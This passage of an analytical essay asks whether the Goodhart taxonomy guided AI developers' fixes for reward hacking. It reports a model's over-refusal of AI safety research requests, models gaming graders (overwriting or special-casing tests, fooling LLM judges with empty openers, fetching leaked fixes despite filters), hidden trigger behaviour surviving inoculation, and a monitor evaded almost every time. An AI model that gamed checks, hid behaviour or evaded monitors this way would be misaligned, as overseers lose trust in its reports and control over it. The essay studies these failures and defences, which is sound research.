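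GRAFT has considerable limits. Ward's team tested it in reinforcement learning only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, which answered in a single turn. The monitors were simple programmed rules, and the team chose environments where penalties were known to fail. GRAFT can't help if the model comes to hack on every attempt, because the model then never produces an honest solution to learn from. Useful skills may also end up in the adapter that the developer deletes. Africa and Holmes found signs of this when they tried GRAFT on larger models with supervised fine-tuning. On a coding task with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, GRAFT cut the share of hard-coded answers to 2.3%, but only 32.3% of answers were correct. With a form of inoculation, 5.3% of answers were hard-coded and 67.0% were correct.

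GRAFT also needs some hacks that the monitor can flag. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a version without labels that suppressed about 63% of hacking, less than the labelled versions did.

### Objections to inoculation, and replies

A model may hack more if its prompts tell it to. In *Countdown-Code*, two models trained with an inoculation prompt hacked in nearly 100% of training attempts, but almost never after the researchers removed the prompt. Frequent hacking during training can still interfere with learning. If a model hacks in seven of eight attempts and solves the problem honestly in the eighth, all eight earn the same reward, so the model does not learn to prefer the honest solution.

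The drawback of inoculation depends on how many tasks the model can hack. When Ward's team blocked hacking on half of their puzzles, inoculation did as well as GRAFT at both solving puzzles and avoiding hacks. In recontextualisation, a variant by Azarbal and colleagues, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages hacking, then learns from them under a prompt that permits it. The developer thus inoculates any hacks that still occur without asking for more of them. Developers can also use inoculation as a backup for hacks that remain after they harden the environment.

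Dubiński and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that inoculation may hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a data set that made it claim to be Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name when the question included a certain formatting instruction. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this. But when they put the same prompt back after training, the model claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. It often did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary prompts would have missed this.

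Dubiński's team also explains why Anthropic's results might be better than theirs. MacDiarmid's models learned from their own answers, as models do in reinforcement learning, and reasoned before answering. Dubiński's team tested each condition separately by fine-tuning models on deliberately wrong trivia answers. Under the original inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's answers, and 11.6% after learning from its own. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it. Both conditions reduced the hidden behaviour without eliminating it, but the team did not test them with reinforcement learning.

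Africa and Holmes propose replacing the English instruction with a new token, training the model to associate that token with the bad behaviour, and deleting it before release so that users cannot type the trigger. In one test with reckless sports advice, typing the English label made 32% of answers misaligned after ordinary inoculation with some clean examples, compared with 0.1% after training with the new token. The method also worked for reward hacks but failed for flattery and harassment. It only hides the behaviour, and attackers with access to the model's parameters could recover part of it in two of three models.

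Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, question whether the content of the instruction matters as much as it seems, because any fixed prompt used during training might teach the model to behave differently once the prompt is removed. This probably explains only part of the effect. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as "don't use C#", worked much worse than instructions to hack. Tan and colleagues got no protection from a placebo that closely resembled their working prompt but didn't mention the flaw in the code.

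Inoculation may also not survive long training. After enough rewarded hacks, a model might keep hacking regardless of its prompt. Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that the protection weakened with more training steps in two of their four settings, including reward hacking. The method also requires developers to know about a hack in advance, and if they know exactly how it works, they can often patch it instead.

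### The best case for the adversarial category

Garrabrant's categories describe how a proxy diverges from a goal. Inoculation changes how the model generalises from rewarded hacks, which the taxonomy doesn't cover, and leaves the gap between proxy and goal in place. Wichers and colleagues say they change their instructions to match the flawed grader, where others would improve the grader to match the task. The hack still earns full reward and is as far from the developer's goal as before.

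A defender of the taxonomy could answer that these fixes are about adversaries. On this view, the danger of a rewarded hack is that it trains the model to work against its developer, and inoculation prevents this by making the hack an act of obedience. Somebody who worked on the Wichers project gives some support to this reading in a forum thread, *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*. The original theory, according to this comment, was that matching the instructions to the rewarded behaviour would keep the model corrigible, meaning willing to accept direction and correction. (The commenter now thinks it works differently, by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data does.)

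But the adversarial category describes what an agent that already has a different goal will do to the measure. It does not explain how training could produce such an agent, so a developer could not have derived the idea of permitting the hack from it. Garrabrant advised hiding the proxy, whereas an inoculation prompt may even list the grader's weaknesses for the model to read. Wichers and colleagues cite neither Goodhart nor Garrabrant, and the documented source of inoculation is Betley's control experiment. Inoculation gets the grade "no counterpart".

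GRAFT is a better case for the adversarial category. Ward and colleagues keep the monitor out of the reward so that training cannot teach the model to exploit the monitor's blind spots. They also double the updates to the forget adapter, partly to stop the monitor from acting as an indirect reward. These choices have much the same purpose as Garrabrant's advice on secrecy.

Secrecy, however, withholds knowledge of the measure, whereas GRAFT removes the reward for evading it. A model that knew every rule in the monitor would still earn nothing extra by getting round it, and the grader that the model exploits is not hidden. Keeping the monitor out of the reward is therefore at most a loose match to secrecy, and Ward and colleagues don't link the two. They cite Manheim and Garrabrant only among several works that define a misspecified reward. The other half of the method, storing the hack in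 parameters and deleting them, resembles nothing in the taxonomy. It comes from gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024 as a way to confine what a network learns to chosen parts of it.

Penalties and screening also get "no counterpart", because Garrabrant doesn't advise developers to watch each attempt, or say whether to punish a suspected hack or discard it. A reward that counts flagged hacks against the model is a better proxy, but, as with rewards for honest reports of failure, that description fits almost any improvement to a grader. The 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues came closer to these fixes by proposing a reward function that actively searches for behaviour people would rate low.

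## How far the categories appear in developers' own documents

None of the fixes so far has been graded "documented use". Those grades rest mostly on the papers that describe each fix, and a company might discuss the categories elsewhere, such as in its reports on how it trained and assessed a model. Searching such documents for the categories' names is a crude test, but it doesn't require judging whether a fix resembles a piece of advice.

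### A search of six documents

The search terms were "Goodhart", the four category names, and the surnames Garrabrant and Manheim. Of the six documents in the sample, one is OpenAI's paper by Baker and colleagues on monitoring a model during training. The other five come from Anthropic and assess the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. They are the *2025 pilot risk report*, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the *Risk Report* for February 2026, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and the *Risk Report* for August 2026.

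| Document | Part searched | "Goodhart" | Category names | Garrabrant or Manheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, March 2025 | All | No | "Causal" and "adversarial", in ordinary senses | No |
| Anthropic, *Alignment Risk Update*, April 2026 | First 64% | Yes | "Causal" and "adversarial", in ordinary senses | Not in this part |
| Anthropic, *Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026 | First 37% | Yes | "Adversarial", in an ordinary sense | Not in this part |
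| Anthropic, *Risk Report*, February 2026 | Start of contents list | Probably, in a heading | Not counted | Not counted |
| Anthropic, *Risk Report*, August 2026 | Contents list | Not in the headings | Not counted | Not counted |
| Anthropic, pilot report, 2025 | Opening | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

OpenAI's paper is the only document in the sample shown not to name the categories at all, since a word missing from part of a document may appear in the rest. The sample contains nothing from Google, DeepSeek, or the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It is too small to show how often developers name the categories, but it shows how two leading companies write about the problem.

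### OpenAI's paper

Baker and colleagues could have mentioned Goodhart in many places. They begin with the difficulty of designing proxies that a model can't exploit, and illustrate it with Hanoi in 1902, where the government paid for rat tails and people began to farm rats. Manheim and Garrabrant use a cobra story with the same pattern to illustrate one form of the adversarial category, but Baker and colleagues took their example from a historian's article.

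Their 76 references include nothing by Garrabrant or Manheim. They do cite the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, which gave Goodhart's law its popular wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. They also cite a 2022 formal definition of reward hacking by Joar Skalse and colleagues, and OpenAI's 2016 post about the boat race.

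At least one co-author, Leo Gao, knew the categories. He discussed all four in his 2022 study of learned graders, which the paper cites. But according to the contribution statement, he helped with early experiments, so he may have had little influence on the wording.

"Adversarial" comes closest to Garrabrant's sense in a figure caption about using a monitor to reject suspicious answers. If the monitor misses some bad behaviour, what remains will be "adversarial with respect to the monitor". Suppose half of a model's answers are hacks, and the monitor catches 95% of them and never flags an honest answer. The share of hacks among the accepted answers is then:

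0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) = 4.8%

The monitor missed every one of those hacks. This is a little like Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model, where the regulator's own selection favours the agent. Still, the caption doesn't refer to their model, and anyone who works on security would use the word this way.

A model penalized for suspicious reasoning learned to hide its intentions. Baker and colleagues coined the term "obfuscated reward hacking" for this, though they could have called it adversarial Goodhart.

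### What Anthropic means by "Goodharting"

Anthropic uses Goodhart's name for a problem with testing models, not for reward hacking. The *Sabotage Risk Report* has a section headed "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". Contamination means the model has trained on the data used to evaluate it. Anthropic uses Goodhart's law for the milder problem that an evaluation predicts behaviour less well if it closely resembles the training environments.

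The *Alignment Risk Update* uses the term more broadly. "Goodharting" there means any overfitting effect in which a model does well on an evaluation without behaving equally well in comparable situations, and contamination is now one of its causes. The term seems to be an informal label whose meaning varies by writer. Both documents link to Wikipedia's article on Goodhart's law.

Anthropic names three practices that could distort its evaluations, and Garrabrant would probably have put them in different categories:

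- Training on an evaluation raises the score without necessarily improving behaviour elsewhere. That is close to causal Goodhart, although Garrabrant counted many cases of overfitting as extremal.
- Adjusting the training again and again until an evaluation improves selects partly for luck, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 checkpoints. That is regressional Goodhart.
- Supervising the model's written reasoning can teach it to conceal things, which is closest to adversarial Goodhart.

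Manheim and Garrabrant complained in 2018 that people discussed these failures in ambiguous terms and ignored the distinctions between them. Anthropic likewise uses a single word for several mechanisms, but its safeguards differ from one practice to the next. To prevent contamination, it uses canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text placed in public test sets so that developers can find those sets and exclude them from training. It also avoids training on written reasoning, although a technical error gave the reward code access to that reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes.

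To guard against repeated adjustment, Anthropic never trains on its audits and monitors or tunes fixes against them. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, staff build a small separate evaluation that reproduces it, tune the fix against that evaluation, and draw the training data for the fix from a third source. Anthropic compares this to "the classic train / val / test split", the standard way of dividing data in machine learning. Anthropic named the worry after Goodhart's law but took the remedy from machine learning practice, so this counts as mention only.

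### Garrabrant's advice under other names

Two passages in the *Alignment Risk Update* resemble his advice more closely than the ones that mention Goodhart.

In one case, a Claude model had begun to refuse too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic staff first showed that certain stylistic features of the prompts were causing the refusals. They traced this to an imbalance between existing sets of training data and corrected the imbalance, without training on any safety-research requests. Anthropic could have trained the model to accept such requests, but that would have lowered the measured refusal rate even if the underlying cause remained. Anthropic has also deliberately left some behaviours alone, such as whistleblowing, because it has not yet studied their causes well enough.

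Anthropic's method is much like the caution Garrabrant recommended for causal Goodhart, which was to establish what causes what before acting on a measure. A search for "causal" even finds Anthropic's description of the method. But Anthropic calls it root-cause analysis, a term engineers have long used, and a careful scientist would check causes anyway.

In the other passage, Anthropic concedes that its monitoring of its own staff's Claude agents relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system, and the best attack strategy evaded the monitor almost every time. The public version of the document omits details of known weaknesses, partly so that future models will not learn them from training data.

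Like Garrabrant, Anthropic doubts that secrecy would hold against a strong enough adversary. It expects its safeguards to work less well if a competent human, or an earlier Claude model that knows the weaknesses, plants instructions in the training data. However, the document's phrase "security by obscurity" is an old one in computer security, and the document doesn't connect it with Goodhart. Both passages are unlinked matches.

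### Anthropic's own classification

Anthropic sorts failures before describing its safeguards, but it uses its own list. The *Alignment Risk Update* gives five possible sources of misaligned behaviour.

| Source | What happens | Would the later stages of training show signs? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misalignment | Training rewards the bad behaviour itself, such as hard-coding tests | Yes |
| Emergent misalignment | Training rewards one bad behaviour, and different ones follow | Yes |
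| Pretraining misalignment | The model learned the behaviour from its original text, and later training did not remove it | No |
| Proxy misalignment | Examples that look harmless one by one are unbalanced as a set, and the model draws the wrong lesson | No |
| Deceptive alignment | The model hides its reasoning and behaves well on purpose | No |

"Proxy" here does not refer to a measured quantity that stands in for a goal, so searching for the word would have been misleading.

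Anthropic presents its checks on environments and its monitoring of training data as measures against the first two sources on the list, with inoculation prompting as a backup against emergent misalignment. For harder cases, it relies more on audits and on monitoring how staff use the model. None of the six documents connects a Goodhart category to a safeguard in this way.

The two classifications also differ in purpose. Garrabrant's describes how a measure diverges from a goal, while Anthropic's identifies where a model's bad behaviour came from and whether anyone could have predicted it. Anthropic's is more useful to a company deciding which training data to inspect.

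### Links through people

Evan Hubinger is the clearest personal link between the categories and a developer. In 2019 he, Garrabrant, Skalse and two others published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper about models that acquire goals of their own during training. Hubinger later led alignment research at Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in a series that later mentioned Goodhart's law, lists him as one of its two internal reviewers.

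Nothing in the documents shows that he introduced the four categories, though someone in his position could easily have done so. The later reports refer readers to Wikipedia.

The 2019 paper also introduced the term "deceptive alignment", for a model that behaves well in training in order to protect a different goal. This term did reach both companies' documents. Anthropic includes it in its list of five sources, and Baker and colleagues use it and cite a 2022 post by Hubinger on how to monitor for it. By 2026 the term was common throughout the field, so Hubinger need not have brought it to Anthropic himself, but it began as an idea from Garrabrant's circle, published about eighteen months after the taxonomy.

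Skalse, the lead author of the definition of reward hacking that Baker and colleagues cite, is a second link. Through co-authors, OpenAI's paper is only two steps from Garrabrant. That shows how small the field is, but co-authors don't necessarily pass on every idea.

### Links through teaching and vocabulary

An engineer could also have learned the categories from a summary. In 2019 Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, researchers at DeepMind, matched the specification problems in an existing classification of AI safety problems to Garrabrant's four types. This made the names available to colleagues at a company that now trains reasoning models. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, listed the four types in her 2024 survey of reward hacking, about four months before Baker's paper appeared. Her survey is perhaps the most likely place for an engineer working on reasoning models to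 have come across them.

Summaries of Garrabrant's categories tend to omit his advice on what to do about each one, so a reader could learn to label a hack without learning how he suggested addressing it. MIRI's *New paper*, Garrabrant's announcement of the 2018 paper, gives each category a definition, a model and a basketball example, but no remedy. Weng's list gives only short definitions. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a topic page on Goodhart's law that does not name the categories but suggests Garrabrant's essay and Wikipedia's article as further reading.

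Goodhart's name has spread furthest. A group that tests AI systems now calls itself Goodhart Labs. The name shows that the group expects people in the field to recognise Goodhart's law, but it could have come from any account of the law since 1975.

### Unused, or too familiar to cite?

A defender of the taxonomy could say that the categories have become part of how people think about reward hacking, so developers don't cite Garrabrant for them, just as they don't cite anyone for overfitting.

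How much the silence counts against this depends on how often a company that used the categories would name one. Suppose that, before looking at any documents, use and non-use seem equally likely. If a company that used the categories would name one in 30% of its documents, a single silent document raises the probability of non-use to:

1/(1 + 0.7) = 59%

Ten documents that mention no category would raise it to 1/(1 + 0.7¹⁰) = 97%. If such a company would name a category in only 5% of its documents, ten would raise it to just 63%. Both figures are too high for ten documents from one company, because those documents share authors and writing habits.

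Anthropic lists deceptive alignment and convergent instrumental power-seeking, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, without citing a source for either. It uses Goodhart's name with only a link to an encyclopaedia. When a term is familiar, developers seem to drop the citation but keep the name. If the four categories were equally familiar, "extremal" or "regressional" should appear somewhere without a citation, but so far neither has. Baker and colleagues don't seem to leave out citations because something is well known, since they cite a history article for an anecdote about rats.

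The best reply from those who think the categories shaped developers' fixes is that the categories have older names. Someone who learned about regressional Goodhart from Garrabrant might write "regression to the mean" or "noise", and might call extremal Goodhart "overfitting". Searching public documents can't detect that kind of influence. Other evidence could, if it would look different depending on whether the categories had influenced the developer.

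| Evidence | If developers did not use the categories | If the categories were too familiar to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Internal notes | Engineers describe each hack by what the model did | Engineers sort hacks by type of proxy failure, then choose a fix to suit |
| Interviews | Engineers know the law but not the four types, or apply them only afterwards | Engineers explain a choice between fixes by the type of failure, without prompting |
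| Order of fixes | Each fix follows a failure that somebody observed | Some fixes come before the failure they prevent, and match the advice for its category |

A few public documents show how engineers describe hacks. In a test on a set of realistic hacks, Anthropic's training monitor caught about 90%. Anthropic describes the ones it missed by what the model did, such as completing only the part of a task that would be graded, or stating a wrong answer so confidently that a model grader accepted it. Baker and colleagues list rarer hacks in equally concrete terms. Both fit the first explanation, although engineers may write differently to each other than they do for publication.

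Better evidence exists but is not public. Anthropic removed some text from its sections on checking environments and on Goodharting to protect intellectual property, and planned to show that text to some outside reviewers. A reviewer could report whether the text names any of the categories without revealing anything else. Interviewing engineers would require more care, because asking whether they had thought of a hack as causal Goodhart invites them to agree. It would be better to let them describe a fix before mentioning Goodhart.

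Developers mostly fixed problems after seeing them, which suggests that they weren't using the Goodhart categories. OpenAI patched the early exit after it had spread, and began rewarding admissions of failure after earlier models had bluffed. Anthropic added environments that penalise privilege escalation (gaining access that nobody granted) and destructive workarounds after staff had seen an early version of Mythos Preview do such things. In one exception, OpenAI had barred its model from editing the tests before the model found a way round the ban through other libraries. Baker and colleagues call the ban a standard mitigation but don't say where it came from. Published accounts probably understate how many fixes came first, because precautions that work leave no incident to write about.

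## Could the categories have picked the right fix? A test on documented hacks

Developers may have overlooked categories that would have helped them. One test is to categorize hacks that developers have already fixed and compare Garrabrant's 2017 advice for each category with the fix that worked. Hindsight makes it easy to pick a category that leads to the known fix, so it is fairer to consider the advice for every category that fits a hack.

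### Special-casing the visible tests

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen language-model team, reports signs of overfitting to visible tests in 30% of one model's attempts to repair code.

Garrabrant counted many cases of overfitting as extremal Goodhart, for which he advises regularising or settling for less than the highest score. Neither would help much with the fake prime-counting function. A pass-or-fail reward gives it the same score as a real one, so a developer who avoids top scores rejects both. Regularising by penalising complicated programs could even favour the fake, because returning two fixed answers takes less code than counting primes. With hundreds of visible tests, the fake would be longer and the penalty might start to work.

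A developer who chose the adversarial label would have read the advice to keep the proxy secret and would have hidden the tests. That is the right fix, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes hidden tests as the source of reward in repository tasks. But nothing in the hack itself is evidence of an adversary, since curve-fitting software also overfits and has no goals of its own.

### Overwriting the test function

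The fix for this hack is to keep the tests out of the model's reach. *Maco-RL* (2026) isolates and restores the protected test files so that the model's edits can't affect its score. In *One to More, More to One* (2026), the grader replays the model's changes to the code and runs tests that only the developer controls.

The hack looks like a textbook case of metric manipulation. Working code normally makes the tests pass, so in the 2018 paper's causal diagrams an arrow leads from the goal to the measure. Metric manipulation cuts that link by setting the measure directly, as a check that always returns "true" does.

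However, Manheim and Garrabrant use that label only when the party that relies on the measure also alters it, as with the teacher who alters grades. In training, the developer relies on the tests and the model alters them, so the hack belongs with the adversarial effects.

More precisely, it is what they call a normal cobra effect, and the cause the developer overlooked is the content of the test file. They add that this is also a form of causal Goodhart, so their paper supports both labels, and the advice depends on which one the developer picks.

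| Label | Garrabrant's advice | What a developer might do | Effect on the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Select by the proxy instead of acting on it | Keep the attempts that pass | None, because attempts that overwrote the tests also pass |
| Adversarial | Keep the proxy secret | Hide the test files | Prevents direct edits, but not a program that replaces the checking function as it runs |
| Adversarial | Use a very simple proxy | Check only the exit code | Makes cheating easier |

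Garrabrant also gave a test for causal Goodhart, which is that it disappears when someone samples cases with a high proxy value instead of creating them. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 20 solve the task, 5 overwrite the tests and 75 fail. A developer who picks one of the 25 passing attempts at random gets a hack 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick from all 100. Sampling from the passing attempts makes hacks more common, so by Garrabrant's test the failure is not causal from the developer's point of view.

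Better advice came from a revision of the categories. Krakovna and Kumar's 2019 mapping, which Krakovna posted under the name Vika (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, treats the agent as the one who intervenes. It classes tampering with the reward as causal and draws it like this:

U* → U ← W

U* is the true objective, U is the reward, and W is something else that affects the reward, such as the reward function's parameters. The remedy is to change the diagram so that the agent has no incentive to tamper. Locking the tests does this by taking W out of the agent's control. The solutions the post mentions are research proposals, such as rewarding actions that an overseer approves of, but a developer who followed its reasoning would at least have looked for the right kind of fix.

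### What Garrabrant expected of causal failures

In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, because most AI systems did not act in the relevant kind of environment. He added that those that did could easily avoid such errors.

If he would have classed reward tampering as causal, he missed an example that Amodei and colleagues had published eighteen months earlier. If he would have classed it as adversarial, his remark is consistent, but the causal category then excludes the hack that seems to fit it best. Either way, naming the mechanism did not help him foresee where it would matter. He was right about most systems of the time, and he did not say that examples would never appear. Krakovna and Kumar supplied one within two years. But a developer who read the essay in 2017 would have learned to worry least about the category that now seems to describe test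 tampering.

### Pleasing a learned grader with long answers

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a grader that scored longer answers higher whether or not their reasoning was better. The Chinese company MiniMax first tried to correct the grader before training, with more varied data, adversarial examples and changes to its architecture. These measures often failed once reinforcement learning began. MiniMax then monitored training for answers that grew longer without solving more tasks, and recalibrated the grader whenever this happened. It also clipped and normalised rewards to make them less sensitive to extreme values.

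The causal label suggests checking, before training, whether length itself makes answers better. That check would reveal the bias, but MiniMax already knew about it and could not remove it in advance. The extremal label is more useful because it covers the case where a grader works on today's answers but fails on the unfamiliar ones that training produces later, which would explain why the early corrections weren't enough. The advice that goes with this label, to avoid extreme scores, also resembles the clipping. But it does not include recalibrating the grader during training, which MiniMax describes as its core strategy.

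*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training problems, comes closer to Garrabrant's advice. For models that earn reward with repetitive text, it recommends a KL coefficient of at least 0.005, a penalty for repetition and limits on the reward for length. It also recommends a held-out judge, because the failure does not show up in the reward itself. These fixes amount to regularisation and a second proxy. MiniMax, however, managed without a KL penalty.

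### Fooling a language-model judge

Some judges accept a bare colon or an empty opening phrase. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model's answers shrank to such openers, fewer than 30 tokens long.

A developer who classed this hack as adversarial would have kept the judge's instructions secret, which would probably have made no difference because a model can find such an opener by trial and error. The category's other advice, to use a very simple proxy, is better because it suggests checking answers with a fixed rule. But developers often use judges because rules reject correct answers written in unexpected forms.

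The fix implied by the extremal label is to limit how far the model can move from its starting point. The KL divergence rose sharply during the failed run, so a limit might well have stopped the collapse, but the judge would have been just as easy to fool. Adding more judges would not have been a reliable fix either, because majority voting sometimes made the problem worse.

Retraining the judge was the fix that worked. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written answers, cut each to its first sentence, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to 160,000 existing examples. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten empty responses used to test them, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human graders. Garrabrant's advice to use a better proxy covers this fix, but only because it covers any improvement to a grader.

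### Reading a leaked answer

Developers build many programming tasks from old versions of public code, and the files sometimes include the later fix. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that in 519 of 2,698 tasks from one collection, the finished implementation was still on the project's main branch.

This hack is hard to fit into any category because the copied code works and correctly passes the tests. No Goodhart failure has occurred if the goal is working code. But copying a fix doesn't teach the model to write one. If the goal is skill, the hack looks causal, since skill normally leads to passing tests and the model has passed them without it. As before, the causal advice to select by the proxy fails because attempts that copied the answer also pass.

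Garrabrant's advice to hide the measure comes closer to the fix developers used, which was to remove the answers and block other routes to them. But here the developer has to hide the solution rather than the measure.

### The five results together

The table compares the 2017 advice with the nearest remedy from the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues. It leaves out the advice to use a better proxy.

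| Hack | Plausible labels | Does the 2017 advice lead to the fix? | Nearest remedy from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing tests | Extremal, adversarial | Yes, under the adversarial label | Adversarial blinding |
| Overwriting tests | Causal, adversarial | No | Careful engineering |
| Long answers | Causal, extremal | Partly, under the extremal label | Reward capping |
| Fooling a judge | Extremal, adversarial | No, though it might limit the damage | Counterexample resistance |
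| Leaked answers | Causal, adversarial | Roughly, under the adversarial label | Careful engineering |

The older list does better. "Careful engineering" includes isolating the model from its reward signal, and "counterexample resistance" is very close to what Zhao and colleagues did. The comparison is somewhat unfair because ten remedies have more chances to match than a few lines of advice. The 2016 list also doesn't say which remedy suits which hack, but an engineer could have started work from its descriptions.

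### Disagreements about the labels

People who use the categories do not always mean the same thing by them. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) used them to sort hacks from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of agents doing command-line tasks. Many of the agents had been told to cheat. They call a hack adversarial when the agent reads the grader's code to find the expected outputs, and extremal when it writes a program that passes without doing the task. They say that each category implies a different mitigation, but do not name any.

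Belenky and colleagues also define regressional Goodhart as a correlation that weakens under optimisation pressure. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) uses the term for a correlation that breaks at the optimum. In Garrabrant's version, a higher score is still better on average, so he advises continuing to choose the option with the highest score. A developer who followed that advice when the correlation had broken would make things worse.

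A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, raises three objections to the categories themselves:

- "Adversarial" is too broad. The five hacks support this, because the label fits four of them. The post's author came to accept the category but wanted to subdivide it, for example by separating cases where an agent finds it easier to corrupt the information than to achieve the goal. That subdivision would have picked out test overwriting.
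- "Regressional" stretches Goodhart's law. If taller players are still better on average, height has not stopped being a good measure. The author largely stands by this objection, and none of the five hacks is mainly regressional.
- The categories mix two kinds of definition. Regressional and extremal Goodhart are statistical patterns, while adversarial Goodhart depends on an agent's goals. This makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. The author later accepted the mixture as probably unavoidable, but it is why test overwriting gets one label for its mechanism and another for who did it.

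Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had said the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. They also noted that the types often occur together. That caveat makes the categories more accurate as a description but less useful for choosing a fix, because a hack that fits three categories comes with three sets of advice.

### A later division by where the fix goes

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two broad types. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the developer generally has to change what the model is rewarded for. In the second, the environment has too few constraints, and the developer usually has to fix bugs or enforce unstated rules.

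This sorts four of the five hacks correctly. The fix for long answers and fooled judges is a better grader, and the fix for overwritten tests and leaked answers is a better environment. Special-casing could go under either heading, since a developer can write more tests or hide the existing ones. *AI Finds A Way* acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

The division works better partly because it only identifies which part of the system to repair, not how to repair it. It also had the advantage of hindsight, since it appeared in August 2026, after developers had found these fixes.

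In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz traces every Goodhart failure to a decision-maker's mistaken belief about causes. The mistake may be about which things affect which (structure), the form of a relationship (function), or how chance enters (randomness). In this scheme, test overwriting is a structural mistake whether or not the model counts as an adversary, because the developer did not realise that the model could affect the tests. But overlooking a leaked answer is also a structural mistake, so the label does not distinguish the two hacks. The post leaves reward hacking for future work.

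In a later review of the 2019 post, Krakovna wrote that its low engagement suggested that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than she had thought.

### Diagnosis, and warnings about stronger models

The strongest case for the categories is that they help developers diagnose failures and warn them which fixes will stop working as models improve.

Diagnosis matters when two failures look alike but need opposite responses. Suppose a model's reward keeps rising, but its answers are worse than the reward suggests. Training should continue if the cause is regressional, because quality is still rising, but should stop if the cause is extremal, because quality may have started to fall. Scores from a separate judge can help distinguish the two. According to *What Broke & Why*, the independent judge's score usually drops between steps 50 and 150 when a model has learned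 to exploit repetition. This distinction would have helped with long answers, and perhaps with the fooled judge. In the other three cases, an engineer can see what the model did by reading the transcript.

The case for warnings rests on Garrabrant's remark that secrecy probably won't work against a superintelligent adversary. Current models can already defeat some attempts at secrecy. In one audit for *Avalon-M1*, the developers had removed later changes from the tasks' recorded history, but in 24 of 66 sessions the model still fetched the code or the fix from GitHub. *AuraForge* (2026) reports that hiding only the changes that contained the solution also failed, because agents exploited the rest of the history.

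The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes many new hacks that emerged late in training, when agents tried to reconnect their local copies to GitHub. The developers could not switch off the network because the agents needed it to install software, so they blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a word such as "git" or "curl". They found by inspection that the hacking had effectively stopped. Garrabrant's warning applies to this fix too, since a stronger model might build the link from pieces that the filter doesn't recognise.

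The warning is less informative about the other hacks. It correctly suggests that hidden tests need protection, and *Avalon-M1* found hidden tests in places where agents could reach them. It also gives a reason to expect new tricks against a retrained judge. But it doesn't indicate whether running the tests on a separate machine will stay effective longer than hiding them, which a developer choosing between the two would need to know.

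Other theories also predict trouble with stronger systems. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use an economic model of employers and workers to argue that agents neglect whatever an evaluation leaves out. They assume that pairs of tools create new qualities to get right. If each tool and each pair adds at least one, 10 tools involve at least 10 + 45 = 55 qualities, and 20 tools at least 20 + 190 = 210. An evaluation that covers three qualities per tool would then cover at most 55% of them with 10 tools and 29% with 20. The prediction that hacking will increase as a developer adds tools depends heavily on that assumption, but it is more specific than anything in the taxonomy.

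Developers also reached the general warning without the categories. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve. The paper cites Manheim and Garrabrant only for Goodhart's law in general, so this counts as mention only. The team sorts the hacks into its own two groups, leaks already present in the environment and shortcuts that the model actively seeks out.

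The team found that attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts and 47.3% for those that tampered with the tests. Part of the difference may come from models tampering more on hard tasks, but retrieval still seems to have been the more urgent problem. With a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three benchmarks, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.
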